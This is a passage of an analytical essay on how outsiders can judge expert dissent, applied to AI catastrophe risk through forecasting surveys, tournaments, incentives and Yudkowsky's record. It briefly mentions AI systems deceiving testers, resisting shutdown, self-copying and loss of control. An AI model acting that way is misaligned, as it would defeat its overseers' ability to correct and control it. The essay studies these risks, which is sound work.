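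There is little evidence that people with good judgment on one subject also have it on others. In a survey of readers of the website LessWrong, Alexander found that people whose stated confidence better matched how often they were right were slightly more likely to believe in global warming. The correlation was 0.13, which means that differences in calibration accounted for less than 2% of the variation in belief. Superforecasters' records are better evidence that good judgment lasts over time, but their tournaments tested them only on world events.

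Shared sources are a further problem. Alexander imagines two rival schools of economists, and a survey finding that 66% of one school but only 33% of the other had been right about an old dispute in archaeology. One of Slate Star Codex's readers objected that luck is a more plausible explanation than it seems if the members of each school learned their archaeology from the same source. If a hundred economists took their view from one book that happened to be right, their correct answers amount to a single good guess.

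Yudkowsky's choice of test questions is the most serious weakness. He thought only three answers were certain enough to use: that there is no God, that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, and that philosophical zombies are impossible. According to many-worlds, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. A philosophical zombie is physically identical to a human being but has no consciousness. Many physicists reject many-worlds, and philosophers still argue about zombies, so the test would largely pick out people who agree with Yudkowsky.

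One reader objected that anyone who can't follow the mathematics of quantum theory should accept a substantial chance that many-worlds is wrong. Yudkowsky replied that the test questions only needed to have true answers, however people arrived at them. He is right, but an outsider who can't tell which answers are true can't use the test. Old disputes that later evidence settled would make better test questions, if people recorded their opinions before that evidence appeared.

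Yudkowsky preferred to examine the arguments themselves, and said that general signs of a good dissenter should be "spice, not meat". He thought the strongest sign was probably that a field had ignored its own careful experiments for decades in favour of something more intuitive. One of his examples was Gary Taubes's criticism of dietary science. But many researchers dispute Taubes's theory that carbohydrates are the main cause of obesity, so even the sign Yudkowsky rated most highly can point to a dissenter who may well be wrong.

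Lewis has looked at people with a reputation for being correct contrarians and compares them to venture capitalists. His impression, which isn't based on a count, is that their bold guesses are right more often than chance would predict but still usually wrong. That is consistent with a sign that raises the chance of being right from 5% to 14%. A venture capitalist can do very well by investing in thirty companies and making a fortune from two, but a patient choosing one treatment can't spread the risk that way. Lewis suggests that when a good contrarian attacks a consensus, readers should become less confident in it and perhaps look into the question, but not switch sides.

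For outsiders who do look into a dispute, the researcher Carl Shulman has a useful rule, which is to find the institution's best reasons for what it does before deciding that it is wrong. A dissenter who can't say why intelligent people disagree has probably not understood the dispute. Someone who applied the rule to the Bank of Japan would have found its worries about bad loans and its independence, and could have checked whether the critics had an answer to them. Econlib's *Don't be a contrarian* explains that looking only for problems is a poor method because there is nearly always some evidence against a true claim. It says that a reader who looks for evidence on both sides will usually find that the elites are right. Shulman's rule works less well when an institution keeps its real reasons secret, or when a clever defender invents reasons the institution never had.

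### Yudkowsky's own record

Yudkowsky is a good test case for these methods. He has no academic credentials, so he would be at the bottom of Anderson's ranking, but he has been making public predictions about technology since the 1990s.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) reviewed some of them in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had begun to write as though AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought that many readers were giving his opinion too much weight. Two of the predictions had clearly failed:

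- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive no later than 2010. He expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The others were more debatable. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small team in a basement, with a few deep insights and little computing power, to write a program that would improve its own code and very quickly become far more capable than people. Hanson put more weight on accumulated knowledge and computing power, which fits the later history of AI better, although he also praised a project that turned out to be a dead end. By the early 2010s, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe at around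 50%. Garfinkel thought the arguments available then had too many gaps to support such a high figure.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked bad predictions, that a full review would look better, and that there was about an even chance he would later want to correct something. One of his examples, based on a criticism by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, was that Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave. Garfinkel later qualified this example by linking to a clarification from Shah, and added reflections on what his post had got right and wrong. The two failed dates are better evidence because anyone can score them without settling a technical dispute.

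Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that people with cleaner records had mostly made no big claims. Ngo wrote that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for someone breaking new ground. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but recommended adjusting for that and still taking his general outlook very seriously. Another respondent to Garfinkel's post argued that Yudkowsky had been the best person in the world to listen to about AI risk from about 2004 to 2014, but then conceded that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was probably slightly better. The respondent advised readers to accept Yudkowsky's view that "we're probably doomed", but not a 99% chance of doom.

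Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker and giving reliable probabilities are different skills. Shah showed why the probabilities matter. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 99.99%, work to stop a pandemic from causing extinction can matter in only one possible future out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it can matter in one out of two, which makes the work 5,000 times as valuable. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%. Even compared with 95%, a 50% chance would make the work ten times as valuable.

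Events since 2022 have helped Yudkowsky's record in some ways. He and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had bet, for credit rather than money, on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16% and Christiano gave it 8%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores. Yudkowsky deserves credit for giving the higher probability, but he too had thought the outcome unlikely.

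The basement scenario has proved less accurate. In late 2026 the strongest AI systems come from companies with enormous computing power, and they followed years of steady improvement. But those systems now write most of the leading companies' code and do a growing share of AI research, so Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would speed up its own development looks more plausible than it did when Garfinkel wrote.

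Yudkowsky's main prediction is still unresolved. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and if that forecast is correct, no one will be alive to confirm it. In 2017 he found a way to bet on it by taking the money first. Bryan Caplan paid him $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

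This record is good on spotting important questions early and poor on dates and probabilities. It gives an outsider reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but much less reason to adopt his level of confidence.

### Finding a correct minority with a survey

Sometimes an outsider can find a correct minority without judging any individual. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy described a way to do this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). A pollster asks people what they think the answer is and how many others they think will agree. The pollster then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

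Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 65% say yes and expect 80% of people to agree with them. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that it is obscure, so they expect 70% of people to say yes. The average prediction is that 76.5% will say yes and 23.5% will say no. Since 35% actually say no, the correct answer is surprisingly popular.

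The method works because people who know the right answer often know why others will get it wrong, while people who are wrong don't expect much disagreement. The researchers tested it on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence.

The "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that more people give than the group predicted, can't create knowledge that nobody in the group has. If a pollster asked economists whether there will be a recession in 2045, one answer would almost certainly be more popular than predicted, but only because the economists had misjudged one another's guesses. The method is therefore least useful where expertise is thin.

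The method can also favor a sect's false belief. Suppose that 10% of people believe a false prophecy and know how few they are, while everyone else thinks that only 2% believe it. The average prediction is then 2.8%, which is below the actual 10%, so the prophecy counts as surprisingly popular. Like the people who know about Harrisburg, the believers expect most people to disagree with them, but here that expectation isn't evidence that they know something the majority doesn't.

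## What do the candidate experts on AI risk believe, and how have they forecast?

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody has a track record of predicting one. Five groups still deserve some attention from outsiders, because each knows something relevant.

Machine-learning researchers build and train AI systems, so they know what current models can do and where they fail. But this knowledge doesn't show how a much more capable system would behave or how governments would respond to it. Many also don't know the arguments for worrying. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI specialists and found that only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. They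 may be less worried because they don't know the arguments, but they may also have read little about the subject because they already found it far-fetched.

AI safety researchers study how AI systems go wrong, for example by deceiving the people who test them. They probably know the arguments for catastrophe better than anyone. But people seldom choose this career unless they already think the danger is serious.

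AI companies employ many people from both groups. Their staff see new models months before the public and know how quickly the next ones are improving. But they have no special knowledge of wars or pandemics, and their savings may depend on their employer's success.

Superforecasters have shown that they can weigh evidence and estimate probabilities, but mostly on questions about the coming year, and few of them have trained an AI model. Economists know how earlier technologies spread and why electricity took decades to raise productivity. They have studied the automation of jobs, but not the risk that machines escape their owners' control.

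### How likely do they think a catastrophe is?

The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Its organisers asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. These answers are more than three years old, and the models respondents had in mind were far weaker than today's.

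The answers depend heavily on who is asked. Before the Harvard event mentioned in that paper's title, the organisers asked the audience a very similar question, and the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. People who attend an evening talk on AI and extinction are presumably more worried than most.

A newer source is a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 members, who come from industry, universities and policy work and answer new questions about AI every month. The institute calls them all experts, but their knowledge varies a great deal. The 277 who answered one round included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

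In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. Panel members answered once on the assumption that AI progresses slowly until 2030, remaining a capable assistant, and once on the assumption that by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians:

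| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median panel member also put the chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2100, from any cause, at 15% if progress is rapid. In that case, the typical member thought AI accounted for about two-thirds of the risk.

Specialists, superforecasters and the public all consider smaller disasters much more likely. The institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median specialist gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. So superforecasters don't generally think AI is safe. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as likely causes.

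People who work on extinction risks for a living are more pessimistic. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees how likely humanity was to go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100, from any cause. The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Some attendees worried mainly about disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, and added that such a future might not be bad.

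On Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, the average estimated chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that AI accounted for about 3 of the 5 percentage points. Individual specialists differ far more than these group figures do. The same paper puts the AI researcher Yann LeCun below 0.01%, while Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99%.

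We can't rank the groups directly by these numbers, because the questions cover different outcomes, including human extinction, permanent loss of power, and a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Small changes in wording also matter a great deal when people have no settled opinion. In one test, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% under one phrasing and about one in 15 million under another. Specialists' answers probably vary less than that, but we still shouldn't read much into the difference between 3% and 5%.

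### What economists expect AI to do

Economists have mostly forecast growth and jobs rather than extinction. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The AI experts were 27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers.

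Participants first judged how capable AI would be by 2030, using three scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI could do half the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it could do almost all of those that take five days, and self-driving taxis could go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, it would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks, finish years of research in months or days, and write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. The scenarios described only what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, so participants had to judge separately how quickly businesses would use it.

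The average economist gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. All the groups, then, thought that AI would probably improve a great deal, but they expected ordinary growth anyway. These are the median forecasts of annual growth in American GDP, which had averaged about 2.4% over the previous five years:

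| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

A growth forecast of 2.5% is higher than the roughly 2% that most government and private forecasters expected for the same years. The extra point of growth in the economists' rapid scenario would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than it would be at their ordinary rates. The economists also expected rapid progress to cut the share of adults working or looking for work from about 62% to 55% by then. About half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, would be due to AI, and most of the rest to an ageing population.

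The economists expected machines better than people at most tasks to raise growth only to 3.5%, most commonly because businesses take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity and computers. They also mentioned shortages of power and chips, trade wars and an ageing workforce. These are good reasons to doubt that growth will jump as soon as a new model appears, but weaker reasons for a forecast about 2050, twenty years after AI would be able to do nearly everything. The economists were also unsure of their forecast. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist thought growth in the late 2040s had a 10% chance of being below 1% and a 10% chance of being above 7%.

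Published research varies even more. Karger and colleagues cite one calculation in which AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They also cite a model of a world with human-level AI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse.

The study found that specialists disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it. This runs against the common assumption that economists expect modest effects because they underestimate how fast AI is improving. For example, suppose two economists agree that rapid progress would add one point to growth, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 20%. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.1 points. Two others agree on a 14% chance, but one expects growth of 1% if it happens and the other 7%. Their forecasts differ by 0.14 × 6, or 0.84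 points. The study also found far more disagreement within groups than between them.

Only 147 of the 4,866 specialists invited, or 3%, completed the survey, which took about eight hours. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited, and only two came from the list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Reweighting the answers by experience and region changed the results little, but it can't correct for differences in interest in AI.

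### The persuasion tournament

Specialists and superforecasters already disagreed about extinction in 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether argument would bring them together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters. The others were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or long-term risks in general. As Hadshar and the institute explain, participants worked through four stages:

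1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. People discussed them in teams of their own kind, so that superforecasters talked to superforecasters and specialists to specialists.
3. The organisers combined the teams, and each side tried to persuade the other.
4. Each combined team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts again.

The organisers could not pay forecasters in 2100 for being right about extinction, so they rewarded effort with prizes for accuracy on questions that would be answered sooner, for good written arguments, and for predicting what other participants would say.

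In the final forecasts reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% and 9%. The groups disagreed especially strongly about AI, with AI specialists putting the chance of extinction from AI alone at 3% and superforecasters putting it at 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap.

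Several participants later said the discussion had been thin. There were about 60 questions, and one person recalled that only about a third of their group joined the debate. Some readers also thought the superforecasters knew little about AI risk, while one participant found that most of the worried specialists had only a superficial grasp of machine learning.

The Forecasting Research Institute therefore tried again, this time on AI risk alone. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 11 worried specialists and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent weeks on each other's arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an AI-caused existential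 catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would report that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants expected that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point. The groups agreed much more about the long run. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would do severe and widespread harm to humanity, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. The sceptics mostly doubted that it would happen this century.

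### Whose forecasts have held up?

By 2025 the institute could score dozens of the tournament's short-term questions. Superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall, and the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about extinction. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

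In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed a wider set of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI specialists did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments that leaders predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

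AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Their median answer was about 2054. When Todd wrote, it seemed that AI had solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions with known answers, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July.

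Many of these misses had the same cause, so they count less against Todd than separate mistakes would. AI progress sped up during 2024, and Todd thinks his forecasts were too low mainly because he half expected it to slow down again. That one mistake would have made him wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue.

The accuracy of forecasts also depends on who made them and when. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines another set, which predicted scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large miss was on a test of hacking skills, where AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. But shortly before these forecasts, a new model had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, so the forecasters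 had just seen how quickly scores could rise.

Company leaders deserve some credit for their record, though they could see unreleased models and spend billions of dollars making their own predictions come true. Neither advantage helps much in predicting how those models will affect the world. Most forecasters were right that AI would have little visible effect on GDP or total employment by now. Economists may therefore have underestimated the technology but still been right about the economy so far.

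Superforecasters have started to raise their estimates of AI's importance. In 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity scores 8 and farming scores 9. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the average superforecaster's answer rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the average specialist's from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap between them by about half.

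The panel also forecast when AI would outperform a strong professional at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost. The median specialist gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of after 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047. If superforecasters are still less worried than specialists about extinction, we can no longer explain this by saying they expect AI to improve more slowly.

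### Why forecasting AI's abilities doesn't settle the danger

AI will cause a catastrophe only if people build very capable systems, those systems go badly wrong or someone misuses them, and people fail to stop the harm in time. AI scores on mathematics tests are mostly evidence about the first condition. Suppose two people agree that there is an 80% chance of very capable AI this century, but one thinks such AI would have a 1% chance of killing everyone and the other thinks 25%. Their overall estimates are 0.8% and 20%. Even if both had predicted every test score perfectly, neither would have a reason to change their estimate.

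The Forecasting Research Institute's figures suggest this is roughly where the disagreement lies. Its 2026 panel thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress would. In the smaller study, the worried group's estimate of the danger was about 167 times the sceptics'. The two studies used different people and definitions, so we can't combine them exactly. But even if the sceptics had assumed slow progress and the worried group rapid progress, dividing the gap by five would still leave the worried group's estimate more than 30 times the sceptics'.

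Short-term scores also can't show whether optimists or pessimists are right about 2100 if the two groups make nearly the same predictions for next year. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants in the persuasion tournament agreed much more about AI's near future than about its dangers.

We also don't know how far forecasting skill extends. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He says researchers still need to learn how quickly that success fades on other kinds of question, including what would follow if some event occurred. We don't know how quickly superforecasters' success fades on those questions either.

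The forecasting record still matters. Someone who dismissed AI risk only because they thought human-level AI was a century away should have become more worried since 2022. But the record is a much weaker reason to trust anyone's estimate of what happens after human-level AI arrives.

### What ties does each group have?

Many AI company employees own shares in their employer, or hope to. This gives them a reason to believe that AI will soon be very powerful, and also that the company can control it. Their predictions of fast progress may therefore be somewhat exaggerated, and their descriptions of the danger somewhat understated. Warnings can also help a company, because they advertise how powerful its product is and may invite rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but most people with money in a business would rather not tell the public that its product might kill them.

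Hiring also affects what a company's staff believe. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, took seriously the possibility that AI would surpass people at every task when most of his colleagues avoided discussing it. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) reports that he was about to take leave to join Anthropic. He held his views before he was hired, so nobody had to pressure him into them. If AI companies mostly attract people who already expect AI to transform the world, their staff will agree with one another more than the evidence alone would justify.

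The people most worried about extinction have their own ties. Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI as one of the greatest dangers. Among the specialists in the persuasion tournament, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Much of the field first read the argument for AI risk in Yudkowsky's essays or in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Many of its members have worked in the same few offices in Berkeley, Oxford and London, and are often friends.

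They also share a funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the largest donor to AI safety research for years. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. So some of the critics who depend least on AI companies for their salaries still have indirect ties to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving also paid for the study of AI's economic effects. A funder can influence which questions researchers ask, and so which possibilities people take seriously. But the funding is no reason to think the economists answered dishonestly, and their forecasts were hardly alarming.

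The 2026 summit shows how such ties can affect a survey. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared ideas, shown them memos by central members of the group, and then reported their answers as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that the attendees had a wide range of opinions and that many had probably answered before reading the memos. Both may be right. The attendees' estimates ran from 5% to 95%, so they clearly did not all agree, but their answers do not amount to 59 separate investigations.

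The calmer groups aren't fully independent either. Most economists learned from the same few examples, such as electricity and computers, that new technologies take decades to raise productivity. If AI is different, they will all be wrong together. Most superforecasters come from the same tournament, where they did well partly by staying close to how often things had happened before. This works well for forecasting elections, but it may mislead all of them about something that has never happened. LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, worked for Meta for more than a decade and has since started his own AI company, so he too has a stake in the answer.

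### Worry inside the companies

The heads of two AI companies have warned of catastrophe and gone on building the technology, so the dispute was never quite one between a confident industry and a few outside critics. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10% to 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's continued existence.

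By July 2026 such worries had spread well beyond a few executives. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories included senior people whom a worried junior employee might once have been afraid to contradict, such as Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

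The letter is still weaker evidence than a survey because, as with the list of 700 scientists who doubted global warming, a reader can't tell how many people declined to sign. It also doesn't show that the signatories thought extinction was likely. They asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate halt, and one reason they gave was that no company wants to slow down alone. An employee could support that request while thinking catastrophe improbable.

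Some insiders went further that autumn. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of its race (Chivers 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). The next day Chivers (2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*) reported that Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who had bet against Yudkowsky on the Mathematical Olympiad, now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In October Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% (Irving 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). News reports favour dramatic statements, so these examples show that some senior researchers hold such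 views, but not how many do.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. People can want this for many reasons, including job losses and cyberattacks, so the survey doesn't show that most of them expect extinction. But wanting to slow AI down is no longer a dissenting view among the researchers surveyed.

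Whether someone counts as a dissenter on extinction also depends on the comparison group. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will end human civilisation is twice as worried as the median AI researcher was in 2023, and far more worried than the superforecasters of 2022. But that person would be among the less worried attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, and no more worried than the head of Anthropic.

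## Does the case for trusting dissenters carry over to AI risk?

Yudkowsky sided with the Bank of Japan's critics, and he has also spent two decades warning about AI. It is tempting to see the two disputes as alike, with a powerful institution carrying on while a few people who owe it nothing say it is wrong. But an outsider has much less to go on with AI:

| Condition | Bank of Japan before 2013 | AI catastrophe |
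|---|---|---|
| An agreed theory | Partly. Economists agreed about real interest rates but not about what new money does when rates are at zero | No. Specialists disagree about whether very capable AI would have dangerous goals at all |
| Past cases | A few episodes of deflation and many ordinary changes in interest rates | None |
| Feedback | Regular figures for prices and jobs, but no view of what another policy would have done | Quick on what AI can do, none on whether it will kill people on a vast scale |
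| A wider profession able to judge | Yes, academic economists in other countries | No single one |
| A clear consensus | Of 38 prominent American economists, 20 thought the Bank could have avoided deflation and one disagreed | No. Group medians run from well under 1% to 25% |
| Independent dissenters | Partly. Many had no career at the Bank, but they shared a training | Partly. Many share friends, reading and a funder |
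| A test of who was right | The change of policy in 2013, which people still dispute | None in time to be useful |

Central banking does only moderately well on this list. The Japanese dispute was manageable because someone who couldn't follow the theory could still look up what economists outside the Bank thought.

Even waiting wouldn't settle much about AI. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and the century ends safely. Someone who first thought the two equally likely to be right would still give the pessimist a 47% chance of being right.

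### Why it might carry over

People who know how to build AI may know little about what it will do to the world. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google and spoke publicly about AI's dangers. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *Second-guess AI 'experts'*, replied that AI specialists are not the experts on AI's wider consequences. Cowen asked who understands how a variety of AI systems would check and balance one another, as human institutions do. Understanding this would take both social science and computer science, and Cowen couldn't name anyone who had combined them.

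Cowen wanted readers to discount Hinton's alarm, but the same argument applies to AI researchers who are calm. If building AI gives people no special insight into its consequences, someone who rejects the majority view of AI researchers isn't defying a majority of experts. That makes dissent easier to defend, though it doesn't make the dissenters experts either.

Commercial incentives are also much stronger than at a central bank, since many AI company employees have both a salary and shares at stake. Some still speak out, but these incentives are a reason to give less weight to reassurance from inside the industry.

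The people who worried early about AI also deserve some credit. Lewis has a low opinion of the judgment of the rationalist community, the loose movement around Yudkowsky's writings that tries to reason more accurately. Yet in a 2017 discussion of his own essay, he wrote that it had "one big win (re. AI), yet little else". His praise carries more weight because he is a critic. He didn't explain what the win was, but presumably he meant that the community had seen early that advanced AI deserved serious attention, since no forecast of catastrophe had been confirmed. That is a stronger reason to listen when its members say a subject is neglected than to adopt their probabilities.

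### Why it might not

No outside profession has examined the worriers' case and confirmed it. Cowen remarked that national security specialists, who deal with threats for a living, had not resigned in large numbers to warn about AI. Their silence in 2023 is weak evidence against the case, because probably few of them had looked into it.

Academic philosophers have had more opportunity to examine the arguments for AI risk. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who criticises those arguments, reports that leading journals often reject his papers on the grounds that the arguments he attacks are too poor to discuss. One editor called those arguments the work of "computer scientists verging into bad philosophy of mind and futurism". This is an unfavourable opinion from outside the field, but it comes from people who declined to examine the case in print, whereas the economists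 on the Chicago panel answered the question.

The worriers' views are also correlated. *Ingroup Deference*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, notes that the community has unusual beliefs, for example about the probability that AI will kill everyone. It argues that, to a first approximation, members shouldn't defer to one another's judgment. Outsiders have no better reason than members do to treat each member's view as independent evidence.

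The lack of past cases is perhaps the most serious difference. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: from similar past events, from a trustworthy theory, or from a record of good forecasts. Forecasts of asteroid impacts have the first two. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them work out how often a much larger one should occur and what it would do. To forecast AI risk, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these reveal nothing about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

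They argue that a good record doesn't help either, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerated estimates of rare events. One forecaster might always give the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. If they answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored better under the more sensitive of two common scoring rules, and about a trillion under the other.

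These figures overstate the difficulty. Roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the more sensitive rule if both people answered the same ones and all of them were about events with a true probability below 1%. But nobody has a thousand past events that resemble losing control of a superintelligent machine, so the objection still rests on the lack of similar cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it and to fear it. That is plausible, but people who think AI is terrifying may also refuse to help build it, which would make the risk estimates in a survey of AI researchers too low.

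### The argument from runaway growth

A strong enough theory might make up for the lack of cases. One influential theory, the *singularity hypothesis*, holds that AI will improve its own intelligence at an accelerating rate and soon leave people far behind. In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in less than 18 months, and then becomes infinite.

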